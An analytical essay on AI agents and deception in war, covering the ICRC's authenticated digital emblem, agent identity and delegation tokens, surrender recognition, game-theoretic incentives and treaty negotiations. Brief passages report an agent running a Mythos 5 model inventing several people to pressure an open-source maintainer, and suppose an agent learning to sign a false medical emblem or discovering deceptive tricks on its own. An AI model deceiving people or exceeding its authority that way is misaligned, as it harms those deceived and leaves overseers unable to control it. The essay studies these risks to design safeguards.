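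Painting a false red cross on a roof takes someone a ladder and an afternoon, and a photograph is enough to document it. A program can put perfect copies of a red cross image, a medical transponder code or a relief agency's name on thousands of systems in seconds. *A Cross-Frequency Protective Emblem* (2023), which proposes an emblem that autonomous weapons could read, notes that a drone that spares a marked target may have no way to report it. Its operators may therefore never learn that an emblem stopped it, or whether the target deserved protection.

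Cryptography alone cannot show an AI agent that a protective signal is genuine. The designers of the ICRC's emblem explained in a post for the ICRC (2021) that anyone can generate as many keys and signatures as they like. A signature shows that a message came from the holder of a particular key, but not that the holder runs a hospital. Someone the agent trusts has to vouch for the key.

The check must also work without an internet connection, because an army may jam the drone making it, and it must be secret. Felix Linker, the lead designer, points out that the most important users of this system are attackers, whereas most security systems serve the people they let in (Linker (2026), in *The Digital Emblem*). If reading an emblem left a trace, a hospital or a military unit posing as one could use the emblem to detect attackers, who would then stop looking for it.

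### How the Authenticated Digital Emblem works

The ICRC (2022) described three possible designs. One put a label in a domain name, so that a hospital's address might end in ".emblem". Another built the mark into the numerical addresses of computers on the internet. According to the ICRC's *Modern Warfare; Timeless Emblems*, the organisation chose the Authenticated Digital Emblem (ADEM), which relies on signed statements, after nearly four years of consultations.

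A military hospital that wants to mark its patient database issues the emblem itself. D'Cunha and Vignati, advisers at the ICRC, explain that no international body will control or approve each use, as none does for painted crosses.

The hospital creates a private key, which it keeps secret, and a matching public key. Anyone with the public key can check the hospital's signatures, and changing a single character of a signed text makes the check fail. *ADEM Core Specification* (Linker, 2026) requires the hospital to tie its main key to its web address through the kind of certificate that secures ordinary websites, and the certificate must appear in public logs. The hospital therefore cannot show one key to its allies and another to its enemies, or later deny that a key was its own.

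Next, an authority, such as a government or a humanitarian organisation, signs an endorsement stating that the key belongs to the hospital and that the hospital may issue emblems. The authority can restrict the endorsement to certain addresses and limit how long each emblem is valid.

The emblem is a short signed text that lists the protected systems and gives the times when it takes effect and expires. Linker's sample emblem lasts about 31 days. Copying it to a military server would not protect that server, because the text names the hospital's address. Emblems for domain names are easier to abuse. They cover any machine the name currently points to, so whoever controls the name's records could redirect it to a military server.

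An attacking program can find the emblem through the Domain Name System (DNS), the internet's directory, which programs consult constantly for ordinary reasons. Other versions send the emblem in small packets of data. Whoever runs the directory servers may still see a DNS check. *Oblivious Digital Tokens* (2025) describes a stricter design in which even the marked device cannot tell that it has been checked.

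The program then verifies every signature and date, checks that the emblem stays within the limits of its endorsements, and returns one of five main results.

| Result | What the program has learned |
|---|---|
| Unsigned | Someone displays a mark, as with a painted cross |
| Invalid | A signature, a date or a link in the chain has failed |
| Signed | The holder of a certain key issued the emblem |
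| Organisational | A named organisation has publicly committed itself to that key |
| Endorsed | Another organisation vouches for the issuer |

The last three results can each be trusted or untrusted. The program counts a result as trusted if it already held one of the keys that signed the chain, which its own government might have loaded before the mission. Linker strongly advises against accepting an emblem that is only signed and untrusted, unless the checker can confirm the key in some other way. But in his specification, every emblem except an invalid one signals that its target is protected, so an army has to decide how much proof to require.

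The agent also has to decide whose cryptographic keys to trust. An army has little reason to believe an enemy health ministry, which could endorse the computers of an ammunition depot. An endorsement from a neutral state would be more credible, but that state might be unable to inspect a hospital it was asked to endorse. Who should certify humanitarian organisations was still undecided in July 2026, according to La Télé's *CICR : phase d'opérationnalisation d'un emblème humanitaire numérique* (2026).

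Emblems stop being valid mainly by expiring. If a thief steals the hospital's main key, the hospital can have its certificate revoked, and the organisational check then fails. But a drone that has been out of contact since morning will not have received notice of a revocation at noon. Shorter emblem lifetimes would limit the damage from a stolen key, but a hospital that lost power for two days could then lose its emblem when it most needed one.

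An enemy could also make a hospital's genuine emblem appear invalid. Linker notes that someone who can tamper with data on its way to the checker can do this by changing one bit of the signature. Software should therefore treat an invalid emblem as a reason to look more closely, not as permission to attack.

Secret checking also makes violations harder to prove. After an attack on a marked hospital, investigators may be able to show that the emblem was available but not that the attacker read it, so a commander could claim that his software never detected it. *Digital Emblems* (Fainchtein, Linker and colleagues, 2026) treats undetectable checking as incompatible with giving the hospital a record of who checked.

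### Tests, standards and the law

The emblem was first tried in a military exercise at Crossed Swords, which NATO CCDCOE opened in Tallinn on 4 November 2025. In *Exercise Crossed Swords*, the exercise directors, Dall and Hladky, list ADEM among the research they included, but they do not report whether the attacking teams looked for the emblem or held back because of it. The exercise also included trials of AI models as planning aids, but Dall and Hladky describe no trial in which an AI agent checked the emblem.

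On 9 July 2026 the ICRC presented the digital emblem prototype at CERN, the physics laboratory in Geneva, and began a second phase that will take several years. According to Swissinfo's *The Red Cross plans to extend its protection to cyberspace*, several national Red Cross societies have tested the emblem, and nobody yet knows what it will cost. ICRC's *The Digital Emblem* (2026) reports that in November the organisers of an internet conference in Wuzhen, China, selected the project as an "outstanding case" of international cooperation. This publicity does not commit any army to look for the emblem.

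The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), an open body that writes many of the internet's technical standards, set up a working group on digital emblems in 2025. Under the IETF's *Digital Emblems (diem)*, the group must finish a list of requirements, then an architecture, then a protocol. In July 2026 the group was still revising the requirements, and the IETF listed ADEM as a related proposal, not as one of the group's own documents. The International Telecommunication Union, a United Nations agency, is working on standards in parallel.

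The group's first protocol will cover only things with a domain name, and its charter excludes methods that work by proximity, such as Bluetooth and QR codes. The planned standard would therefore protect a hospital's server but not an ambulance on a road, so it would not yet help a weapon that encounters a convoy like the one White, Kwik and Velenczei imagined. If the standard were extended to vehicles, an enemy could record an ambulance's signed broadcast and replay it from a truck. The signature would still be valid, so the weapon would also need proof that the signal came from the vehicle in front of it.

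Treaty law does not yet specifically provide for a digital emblem. In October 2024 the states party to the Geneva Conventions joined in a resolution on cyber operations, but it only encourages the ICRC "to further assess and clarify the specific purpose and technical feasibility" of such an emblem (quoted in Rodenhauser, *The ICT resolution of the 34th International Conference*). States could add the emblem to Annex I of Additional Protocol I, where they defined the flashing blue light for medical aircraft in the 1970s, or negotiate a new protocol, which would take longer. Laurent Gisel of the ICRC told Swissinfo that the existing rules on misuse, including the duty of states to suppress it, would then apply in full. Until states act, one accused of faking a digital emblem could argue that it is not yet a recognised sign.

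### Proving that an agent may make an offer

Companies face a similar problem with commercial AI agents, which may buy goods or sign up for services on someone's behalf. In *IDs for AI Systems* (2024), Alan Chan, Noam Kolt and colleagues propose an identifier for each running copy of an AI system. People dealing with that copy could then look up its safety certifications, its past incidents and whom to contact if it malfunctions. Chan and colleagues think identifiers are most useful where an agent could do a lot of damage, for example by moving money or contacting real people.

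An identifier helps only if the other side insists on seeing one. In the AISI incident of July 2026, the agent that pressured an open-source maintainer posed as several people, so it would not have shown an AI identifier. The maintainer could have protected himself by asking all contributors to prove they were human, but that would also have shut out genuine volunteers who prefer to stay anonymous.

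*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025), by Tobin South, Samuele Marro and colleagues, covers an agent's authority as well as its identity. It extends the protocols that let people log in to one website with an account from another. One credential identifies the user, another identifies the agent, and a delegation token links the two and specifies what the user has authorised the agent to do. A service that receives a request can check that a real person is behind the agent and that the request falls within its permissions. Google's Agent Payments Protocol, announced in September 2025, applies a similar idea to shopping, with signed "mandates" that record what a customer has agreed to buy.

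Standards bodies have only begun this work. In February 2026 the U.S. National Institute of Standards and Technology started an initiative on standards for AI agents, and its cyber security centre proposed a project on how organisations could identify agents and limit what they can access. That work concerns businesses and government offices, not armies.

Delegating authority to AI agents could still be useful between enemies. The Hague Regulations define the bearer of a flag of truce as someone whom one side has authorised to communicate with the other. A brigade commander could sign a digital token that lets an agent offer a ceasefire of up to six hours along one stretch of river, until midnight on Friday. The other side's agent could check the signature, the place and the date. If the first agent offered a three-day truce for the whole front, the token would show that the offer exceeded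 its authority, and the recipient could ask to deal with a person.

This would stop a hacker or a third country from forging a truce offer, and it would stop an agent from binding its commander to terms he never approved. But the two sides would have to exchange keys before they needed them, perhaps when they set up a hotline. Commercial agents can also rely on banks to reverse payments and courts to enforce contracts. If a commander breaks a truce his agent was authorised to offer, the victims can use the signature to prove what he promised, but it doesn't help them make him keep the promise.

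### Genuine credentials, false claims

A genuine ambulance can carry ammunition, and its digital signature will still be valid. ADEM's rules forbid issuers to mark systems that also have unprotected uses, but no check can enforce this. Fainchtein and colleagues compare the problem to that of diplomatic pouches, which customs officers may not open and which smugglers have used to move drugs. A digital emblem could prove that a pouch belongs to an embassy, but not what is inside it.

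Software that finds weapons behind a valid emblem should not conclude that the emblem is false. The First Geneva Convention allows medical staff to carry arms to defend themselves and their patients. A medical unit used to harm the enemy loses its protection only after it ignores a warning, which must set a reasonable time limit where appropriate. An agent would have to tell a guard's rifle from a crate of mortar shells, then give a warning and wait, so it should pass the decision to a person.

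Authentication still makes abuse rarer by excluding outsiders. Suppose 100 real medical convoys transmit a code, 40 impostors copy it, and 3 real medical units use it to move munitions. Without a check, 100 of 143 signals are genuine, or 70 per cent. Stopping the impostors raises the share to 100 of 103, or 97 per cent. In the earlier example of false surrenders, a soldier needed more than 90 per cent to make holding fire worthwhile, so the check would turn a signal he should ignore into one he could trust. If about a dozen real units cheated instead of 3, the share would fall below 90 per cent even with the check.

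An agent with access to a signing key could also sign a false emblem. The cyber defence agent that Kwik and Wiese describe in Articles of War would be very unlikely to forge a signature from the ICRC. But if its own army's medical service stored a signing key on the same network, the agent might learn to sign an emblem for a military server. The army would then have certified a false emblem without any officer knowing. Developers could prevent this by keeping signing keys on separate machines and requiring a person to approve each emblem.

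If a signed claim turns out to be false, the victim has much better evidence than a fake website provides, because the signature and the public log show which organisation issued the emblem and who endorsed it. They cannot show the intent that the perfidy ban requires. An army caught with ammunition in a marked ambulance, for example, could blame a dishonest driver.

### Surrendering to a machine

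A hospital can register its keys months before a war, but a soldier may decide within seconds to surrender, and he often has a strong reason not to tell his own side. Nobody could issue him a certificate in advance, because he has to prove that he has changed his mind.

In *Twenty Seconds to Comply* (2015), the philosopher Robert Sparrow asked whether it would be ethical to use autonomous weapons that could not reliably recognise surrender. He thought it could be if the targets had little time to surrender between launch and impact, since people can't surrender to an artillery shell in flight either. A weapon that searches for targets for hours gives people many more chances to surrender. Sparrow expected such weapons to remain controversial until they could recognise surrender reliably.

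Article 41 does not prescribe a gesture for surrender. A soldier might raise his hands, wave a shirt or lie face down beside his rifle. A wounded man may be unable to do any of these, but the article also protects people too badly hurt to defend themselves. An agent using a camera has to distinguish surrender from climbing a wall or throwing a grenade, even at night and through smoke. An army that trains a classifier on staged surrenders cannot be sure that the classifier will recognise real ones. An enemy could also use adversarial patterns to make attacking troops look to the classifier as if they had their hands up.

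Soldiers have already surrendered to uncrewed machines. In 1991 Iraqi troops waved white cloth at an American reconnaissance drone. Ukraine published instructions in 2022 for Russian soldiers who wanted to surrender to a drone, and the next year a Russian soldier near Bakhmut followed one to the Ukrainian lines. In July 2025 a Ukrainian brigade claimed to have taken prisoners using only drones and ground robots. Because people were watching through the cameras, these cases show that soldiers can communicate surrender through a machine, but not that software can recognise it by itself.

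The ICRC recommended in 2021 that states prohibit autonomous weapons that target people, partly because of such difficulties. Without a prohibition, an army could require its weapons to refer every possible surrender to an operator, but a jammed weapon could not reach its operator. It would then have to hold fire whenever a person might be surrendering.

A machine can hold fire at a doubtful surrender with less risk than a soldier can. A rifleman who trusts a false surrender may die, while a robot in the same position may only be destroyed. If its owner loses no more from the robot's destruction than he gains from a genuine surrender, holding fire is worthwhile on average whenever more than half of surrenders are real. This advantage disappears if soldiers are close behind the robot. Somebody also has to collect the prisoners, but a lack of guards would not justify shooting them. If an army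 captures people in unusual conditions and cannot evacuate them, Article 41 requires it to release them and take feasible precautions for their safety.

*A Cross-Frequency Protective Emblem* proposes radio and radar signals to protect medical units and wounded soldiers from autonomous weapons, and soldiers could carry a surrender beacon that works in a similar way. A digital signature could prove that the beacon belongs to an enemy soldier and that nobody has recorded and replayed its signal, but not that the soldier switching it on had given up. Commanders who feared desertion might confiscate the beacons. A weapon that relied on beacons might also attack a surrendering soldier who had lost his, so any such device should add to the ordinary signs of surrender without replacing them.

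### People without a digital emblem

The digital emblem is for military and civilian medical services, the ICRC and the national Red Cross and Red Crescent societies. Many others are legally protected but cannot use it. Fainchtein and colleagues note that most international medical charities use their own logos, even when they could get permission to display the red cross. The first design also excludes journalists, schools and water systems, though later versions might include them. Stéphane Duguin, who heads a foundation that helps charities with cyber security, told Swissinfo that some eligible organisations might lack the money or skills to adopt the emblem.

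Some protected organizations may deliberately remove their emblem. Fainchtein and colleagues require that issuers can take an emblem down, because it could attract attackers. Gisel answers that people may have had the same fear about ambulances in 1864, and that marking them made them safer. The comparison is incomplete, because soldiers rarely gained anything by shooting at an ambulance, whereas an intruder may want the data a relief agency stores. In 2022 hackers broke into ICRC servers that held personal data on more than 515,000 people, and an emblem would make such servers easier to find.

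The emblem makes existing legal protection visible but, as the ICRC has stressed, does not create it, so a hospital without one is just as protected. Software could easily get this wrong. Suppose a region has 1,000 networked systems, 50 of which belong to hospitals and relief agencies. Before anyone adopts the emblem, 5 per cent of unmarked systems are protected. If 40 of the 50 adopt it, only 10 of the remaining 960 unmarked systems are protected, or about 1 per cent. An agent that estimates risk from these percentages would become less careful with unmarked systems, including those ten.

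Developers can avoid this by having the agent treat a valid emblem as a reason to stop and give no weight to a missing one. The agent would still have to examine what each unmarked system does. The same applies to people. Article 50 of Additional Protocol I requires an attacker to treat a person as a civilian in case of doubt, and the person does not have to prove civilian status.

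## What would make states and developers keep such a rule?

Enemies keep a rule when they would lose more from the other side dropping its restraint than they would gain by breaking the rule. No court or police force controls two armies at war, so most of that loss has to come from the victim's response. AI agents could make betrayal more advantageous and harder to trace, and a badly designed training process could teach them to ignore its later consequences.

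### When betrayal does not pay

Suppose two rivals face each other repeatedly, and each gains *V* per round from the other's restraint. Either can betray the other for a one-off gain *G*. With probability *d*, the victim identifies the culprit and permanently abandons restraint. Each side weights the next round by *δ*, between 0 and 1, relative to the current one. If *δ* is 0.9, a gain next round is worth 0.9 of the same gain now, and a gain two rounds away is worth 0.81 of it.

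Losing the other side's restraint for good costs the betrayer *δV* + *δ*²*V* + *δ*³*V* and so on, which adds up to *δV*/(1 − *δ*). The betrayer pays only if the victim catches him, so one betrayal does not pay if

*G* ≤ *d* · *δV*/(1 − *δ*)

This means *δ* must be at least *G*/(*G* + *dV*). With *G* = 5 and *V* = 1, *δ* must be at least 0.83 if detection is certain, and at least 0.91 if the chance of detection is 50%. The table shows how the threshold changes when a tactic spreads to ten times as many vehicles or the victim has trouble identifying who was responsible.

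| Situation | *G* | *d* | Lowest *δ* at which betrayal does not pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| One trick, certain detection | 5 | 1 | 0.83 |
| One trick, even odds of detection | 5 | 0.5 | 0.91 |
| One trick, one chance in ten of detection | 5 | 0.1 | 0.98 |
| Ten copies at once, certain detection | 50 | 1 | 0.98 |
| Ten copies at once, even odds of detection | 50 | 0.5 | 0.99 |

Copying raises *G* because an army could install a false medical signal on all its trucks overnight and use it everywhere before the enemy reacts. Doubtful attribution lowers *d* because the victim of a forged message may not know who sent it, whereas the victim of a feigned surrender usually knows which army the ambushers belonged to.

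Training affects *δ*. In reinforcement learning, developers often give later rewards less weight, and each training run eventually ends. If an agent's score stops counting when its mission ends, the loss of trust a month later has no effect on what it learns. A government that cares about that loss has to build it into the score. With *δ* = 0.9 and certain detection, a betrayal gains the government 5 but loses it 9 in future restraint. Developers would have to subtract about 9 points for each betrayal to give the agent the same incentive, or forbid the tactic altogether.

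The formula also leaves out false accusations. Suppose that in one round out of ten a software fault or a third party's forgery makes an honest side look guilty, and restraint collapses. With *δ* = 0.9 and certain detection, the future loss from a betrayal falls from 9 to about 4.3, because restraint would probably have collapsed soon anyway. A betrayal that gains 5 is then worthwhile, though it was not before. Uncertainty about who did what therefore weakens restraint both by making betrayals harder to trace and by reducing the benefit of staying honest.

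A victim can limit the damage from mistakes by punishing temporarily instead of permanently. In the same example, if there are no false accusations, withholding restraint for eight rounds is enough to make a gain of 5 unprofitable.

### What armies did in the twentieth century

The best evidence on whether real armies behave like this comes from the political scientist James Morrow's *The Laws of War as an International Institution* (2009), which covers the wars between states from the Boxer Rebellion of 1900 to the Gulf War of 1991. Morrow and his assistants used mainly historians' accounts to rate how each country treated each enemy on nine subjects, such as prisoners of war, ceasefires and chemical weapons. Of the 947 ratings backed by evidence, 41 per cent showed full compliance, 32 per cent high, 21 per cent low and 6 per cent almost none.

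The two sides in a war usually behaved alike. Their ratings on a four-level scale differed by more than one level in only 76 of 1,066 cases. Once one side had broken a rule, the chance that the other would break it within five days was about five in six. Morrow accepts that some of these second violations may not have been retaliation, since heavy fighting can push both armies into violations at the same time.

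Treaties made a difference mainly when both sides had ratified them. One side's conduct then tracked the other's 28 to 162 per cent more closely, depending on the comparison, and full compliance was somewhat more common. Compliance was worst when only one side had ratified. Democracies behaved better if they had ratified the relevant treaty, while for other governments ratification alone changed little. Morrow also reported this in the journal article *When Do States Follow the Laws of War?* Democracies that had not ratified had the worst record, partly because no treaty on aerial bombing ever came into force and democracies did most of the bombing. Morrow concludes that a public commitment shared with the enemy restrains governments more than a general sense of what is right does.

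Compliance depended as much on a rule's subject as on the enemy's behaviour. Armies complied best with the rules on chemical weapons, then with those on ceasefires. They did worst on the treatment of civilians, and nearly as badly on prisoners. Morrow attributes these differences to how many people can break each rule on their own initiative. Soldiers cannot use gas unless their commanders issue it, but any soldier can shoot a man who is trying to surrender. The victim's side then cannot tell whether the killing was policy or one man's crime, and feuds start on the battlefield.

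Morrow did not rate perfidy separately, so its place on this scale has to be inferred. Deception by AI agents could belong near either end. If an agent can send only the signals that headquarters has approved, any false signal is a central decision, like the release of gas, and the enemy can treat it as one. If agents are free to discover their own tricks, an army has as little control over them as a general has over thousands of undisciplined soldiers.

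Armies that broke a rule tended to do so early, with the risk of a first violation highest on the first day and down by more than half within a month. Morrow had predicted this, because a side that expects to gain from cheating has reason to do it at once. A rule for AI agents would therefore have to be working before a war began, along with any logs and hotlines it depended on.

A breach in one area seldom led to retaliation in another. When an army mistreated prisoners, for example, the enemy did not generally respond by breaking ceasefires. Morrow calls the barriers between areas firewalls, although he regards his evidence for them as weak. If they exist, breaking one rule in a list of forbidden deceptions need not lead to breaches of the others.

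He also argues that armies need bright lines to tell deliberate violations from accidents. His data support this only modestly. When at least one side had not ratified the treaty, armies responded more strongly to clear violations than to legally doubtful ones. When both had ratified it, they did not, but that group included only ten doubtful cases, too few to show much.

These ratings each cover a whole war, so they cannot show which side was responding to which violation. Many atrocities also leave no record. Other research on whether the laws of war change what states do has produced conflicting results, according to Chilton's *The Laws of War and Public Opinion*. The paper's own survey experiment gave qualified support to the idea that democracies comply when they expect the enemy to do the same.

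### Why one side's breach does not free the other

The punishment that armies in Morrow's study used most readily was retaliation in kind, but IHL forbids much of it. The four Geneva Conventions begin with a promise to respect them "in all circumstances". Under Article 51 of Additional Protocol I, one side's violations do not release the other from its duties towards civilians. The 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties normally lets a state suspend a treaty after the other party seriously breaches it, but it makes an exception for provisions in humanitarian treaties that protect people.

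In the Lieber Institute's *Why Reciprocity Refuses to Die* (2025), the political scientist Bryan Peeler traces the move away from Lieber's more permissive rules to the world wars and the Holocaust. He writes that reformers afterward feared any conditional rule would let a government excuse cruelty by pointing to what the enemy did first.

Morrow opens his study with a case that shows what they feared. On 15 August 1945, after Emperor Hirohito had announced Japan's surrender, Japanese officers near Fukuoka beheaded seventeen captured American airmen. They acted under a 1942 law that treated air raids on Japan as crimes against international law. Their leader, Colonel Yoshinao Sato, later testified that the law aimed to prevent further raids. But the raids had already ended, and the airmen had no say in American bombing policy.

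The ban on retaliation is not complete. Sean Watts argued in *Reciprocity and the Law of War* (2009) that existing law still allows parties to suspend some obligations when the enemy breaches them. When Britain ratified Additional Protocol I in 1998, it reserved the right to answer serious and deliberate attacks on its civilians with measures the Protocol would otherwise forbid.

Neither exception lifts the duty to spare people who surrender, so the victim of a false surrender may not punish the betrayer by refusing later surrenders, even though *V* seems to represent that loss. The victim may still withdraw restraint that the law does not require, such as by refusing local truces, ending prisoner exchanges, or making people who surrender follow a slow and cautious procedure.

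Under a separate agreement on AI deception, a state could suspend its own promises after a serious breach, as with any ordinary treaty, because most of the forbidden deceptions would not involve legally protected people. The promise not to forge emergency traffic should be an exception, because it protects rescuers and sailors who had nothing to do with the breach.

Peeler thinks reciprocity survives in a looser form even where the law rejects it. Governments expect lawful conduct to earn them respect or better treatment from someone, though not necessarily the present enemy. In the American debate over detainees in the early 2000s, John McCain, a former prisoner of war, wanted to apply the Geneva Conventions to enemies who ignored them, so that the United States could demand the same for its own soldiers. The Lieber Institute's *Reciprocity Without Retaliation* describes this as a strategy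 of principled restraint.

The strategy works only if a government cares about its reputation. Janina Dill, an Oxford professor who studies how law affects war, told a Czech newspaper that the United States used to try to repair its reputation after violations in Iraq and Afghanistan but no longer does (*USA se mohou stát nepřítelem Evropy, zavrhly mezinárodní právo*). If she is right, the looser kind of reciprocity has become less reliable, and a rule on AI deception needs to be enforced more directly.

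### Five ways to enforce a rule

| Means | How it helps | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Preserved logs and access for investigators | Raises the chance of detection and clears the innocent | The suspect holds the logs |
| Weapons review | Finds deceptive behaviour before deployment | States review their own weapons, usually in secret |
| Procurement terms | Make companies design for the law from the start | The buyer may not want the limit |
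| Criminal trials | Make individuals pay for a betrayal that benefits their state | They come late and require proof of intent |
| Limits built into systems | Stop deceptions that nobody ordered | The owner can remove them, and outsiders cannot check |

Logs have the most direct effect on the repeated game. In the example with *G* = 5, raising *d* from 0.5 to 0.9 lowers the required *δ* from 0.91 to 0.85. A useful log would contain every signal the agent sent, its software version and the instructions it was following. Investigators would also want the pre-deployment test reports.

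An army could rewrite its logs after an incident. Publishing a short cryptographic digest of each day's log would make this harder, because the digest would reveal nothing about the contents but would no longer match if anyone changed a line. The army could still refuse to show the log, since the enemy could learn from it how the army's agents work. Two rivals could name a neutral investigator in advance and agree to treat a refusal as evidence of a breach. Armed forces at war would probably not agree to this, but navies trying to avoid a war might.

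States can use procurement to settle questions that would come up too late in a review. Sari and Evans (2026) point out in *The military use of AI and the law of armed conflict* that the law of armed conflict binds states, not the companies that sell to them. They found that the British defence ministry's main guidance on military AI has almost 50 paragraphs on ethics and three on law. A company can therefore put years of work into a product before anyone asks whether an army may lawfully use it, and the ministry must then either pay for a redesign or take the legal risk. Sari and Evans want the ministry to work out its legal requirements in detail and give them to industry early.

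For deception, such a requirement could be fairly concrete. A contract might forbid the supplier from rewarding an agent for reductions in enemy fire without checking how the agent achieved them. It might also require the supplier to test whether the agent's signals resemble protective ones and to hand over the results. Suppliers would accept this fairly readily because it costs them little.

Trials have the least effect on a government's decision to keep the rule. An American military commission convicted Sato and 24 other officers in December 1948, more than three years after the killings near Fukuoka, and sentenced nine to death. General Douglas MacArthur commuted the sentences in 1950. The officers could be tried because Japan had lost. A commander who expects to win, or who can blame an agent's training, has little to fear from a court. Trials are still worth holding in clear cases,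 such as when an officer approves a false medical signal after reading the test report.

Limits built into an agent help in the opposite case, where the government wants to keep the rule but the agent might break it. An army could have a separate program check every outgoing message and block medical codes, distress calls and truce offers unless a person approves them. This would protect the army from an accidental breach and from the retaliation that Morrow's figures suggest would follow within days. It would not stop a government that wants to cheat. The two most useful measures are therefore built-in limits for accidents and logs for deliberate betrayal. Each makes the other more convincing, because if a state claims its agent broke the rule by itself, other states can ask to see the log.

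### What developers ask of their models

Some AI companies already publish honesty rules for their models. Anthropic trains its Claude models on a document it calls a constitution. Under the version published in January 2026, Claude should basically never lie to or actively deceive anyone it interacts with, and this includes white lies. It should not deceive third parties on a user's behalf. It should be honest with the other side when it negotiates for someone, though it does not have to look after that side's interests. It should be courteous to other AI agents but may treat them with suspicion if they act in bad faith. Honesty is not one of the constitution's absolute rules, although Anthropic describes it as close to one.

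These rules forbid more than Article 37 does. Under them, a negotiating agent could keep its price limit secret but could not bluff by inventing a rival bidder. A military agent could not send the enemy a false report about an offensive, even though that is a lawful ruse. The rules cover only sincere statements, so lies that Claude tells in a game or a role set up by the user do not break them. A Claude model that misstates its plans in a simulated crisis has not clearly broken them either. A customer could also abuse this exception by presenting a real operation as an exercise.

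OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec. In the versions from late 2025, its rule against lying is a default that is mainly about the user, so it gives less protection to an opponent or an opponent's agent. But OpenAI also lists harms that its models should never help cause, including war crimes. A model that followed this limit would have to refuse to plan an ambush behind a false surrender, but could still help plan a decoy. This is close to the legal distinction between perfidy and ruses, although neither company's document has a rule on either.

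These documents also do not settle what happens in military use. Anthropic wrote the constitution for its general-access models and acknowledges that some specialised models do not fully fit it. Training a model on a written rule does not guarantee that it will follow the rule. Six months after Anthropic published the constitution, an agent running its Mythos 5 model invented several people to deceive an open-source maintainer during the British tests.

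Contracts may matter more. Anthropic refused to license its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous lethal weapons, and on 27 February 2026 the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk, according to Hiebert's *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails*. OpenAI made a deal with the Pentagon the same day. Its head of national security defended the agreement by saying that it allows OpenAI's models to run only in the cloud, which keeps them out of weapons and sensors.

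None of these limits covers deception. A model kept off drones could still write a forged ceasefire offer in a data centre. The episode also shows how hard it is for one supplier to keep a limit that its customer dislikes. Luke Barnes, a researcher at New York University whom Hiebert quotes, expects a "race to the bottom" if governments reward the first company to give way. Developers are also in a repeated game, and a company that expects to lose the contract to a rival has less reason to keep a rule for the sake of later benefits.

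### Where the negotiations stand

The broadest statement so far is a United Nations General Assembly resolution of December 2024, which affirms that international law, including the law of armed conflict, applies to military AI at every stage of its life cycle. Sari and Evans report that 159 states voted for it and two against. The perfidy ban is part of that law, so the resolution covers it without singling it out.

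Support for more specific promises has shrunk. More than 60 countries, including the United States, backed the document from the 2024 summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) in Seoul. At the third REAIM summit, held in Spain in early 2026, only 35 of the 85 participating countries signed, and the United States, China, Russia and Israel did not. Hiebert describes the 2026 text as an attempt to put the earlier principles into practice. The expert commission whose report fed into it recommended keeping humans responsible throughout a system's life and barring AI from authorising nuclear strikes. Hiebert's account mentions no commitment on deception.

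The most formal talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, whose 128 parties decide by consensus. In September 2026 an expert group agreed on elements of a possible instrument on autonomous weapons, without settling whether it should be binding. The convention's Seventh Review Conference, which ended in Geneva on 21 November, gave the experts two more years to develop the instrument and recommend its legal form (News, *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation*, 2026).

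About 100 countries wanted binding rules, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, according to Reuters' *Nations agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028*. CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* adds that Brazil, Austria and five other states unsuccessfully proposed opening negotiations at once. The ICRC regretted the result and noted that 163 states had called for negotiations in a UN committee a month earlier.

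Some observers want to negotiate outside the convention, where one state could not block the result. That would probably produce a stronger text that the main military powers would not join. In Morrow's data, compliance was worst in wars where only one side had ratified the treaty, so a weaker rule that both rivals accept might restrain them more.

In all three reports, the argument in Geneva is about human control, accountability and legal force, not deception. The talks are also too narrow to cover all deception by AI agents. News' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) explains that the convention's experts are dealing with weapons that select and attack targets without human intervention. A rule on those weapons could forbid a drone from broadcasting a false medical code before it attacks. It would not cover a cyber defence agent that poses as the ICRC, or an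 agent that forges a message on a hotline, because neither selects a target.

The Global Initiative to Galvanize Political Commitment to International Humanitarian Law, which the ICRC and six states launched in 2024, instead asks governments to apply the existing rules better. *Naval warfare*, one of the documents it produced in September 2026, states that it creates no new obligations. Its measures to protect merchant ships include better checks on targets, clear notice to shipping and agreed safe harbours. They do not deal with warships that pose as merchant ships, although naval law has traditionally let a warship fly a false flag until it opens fire.
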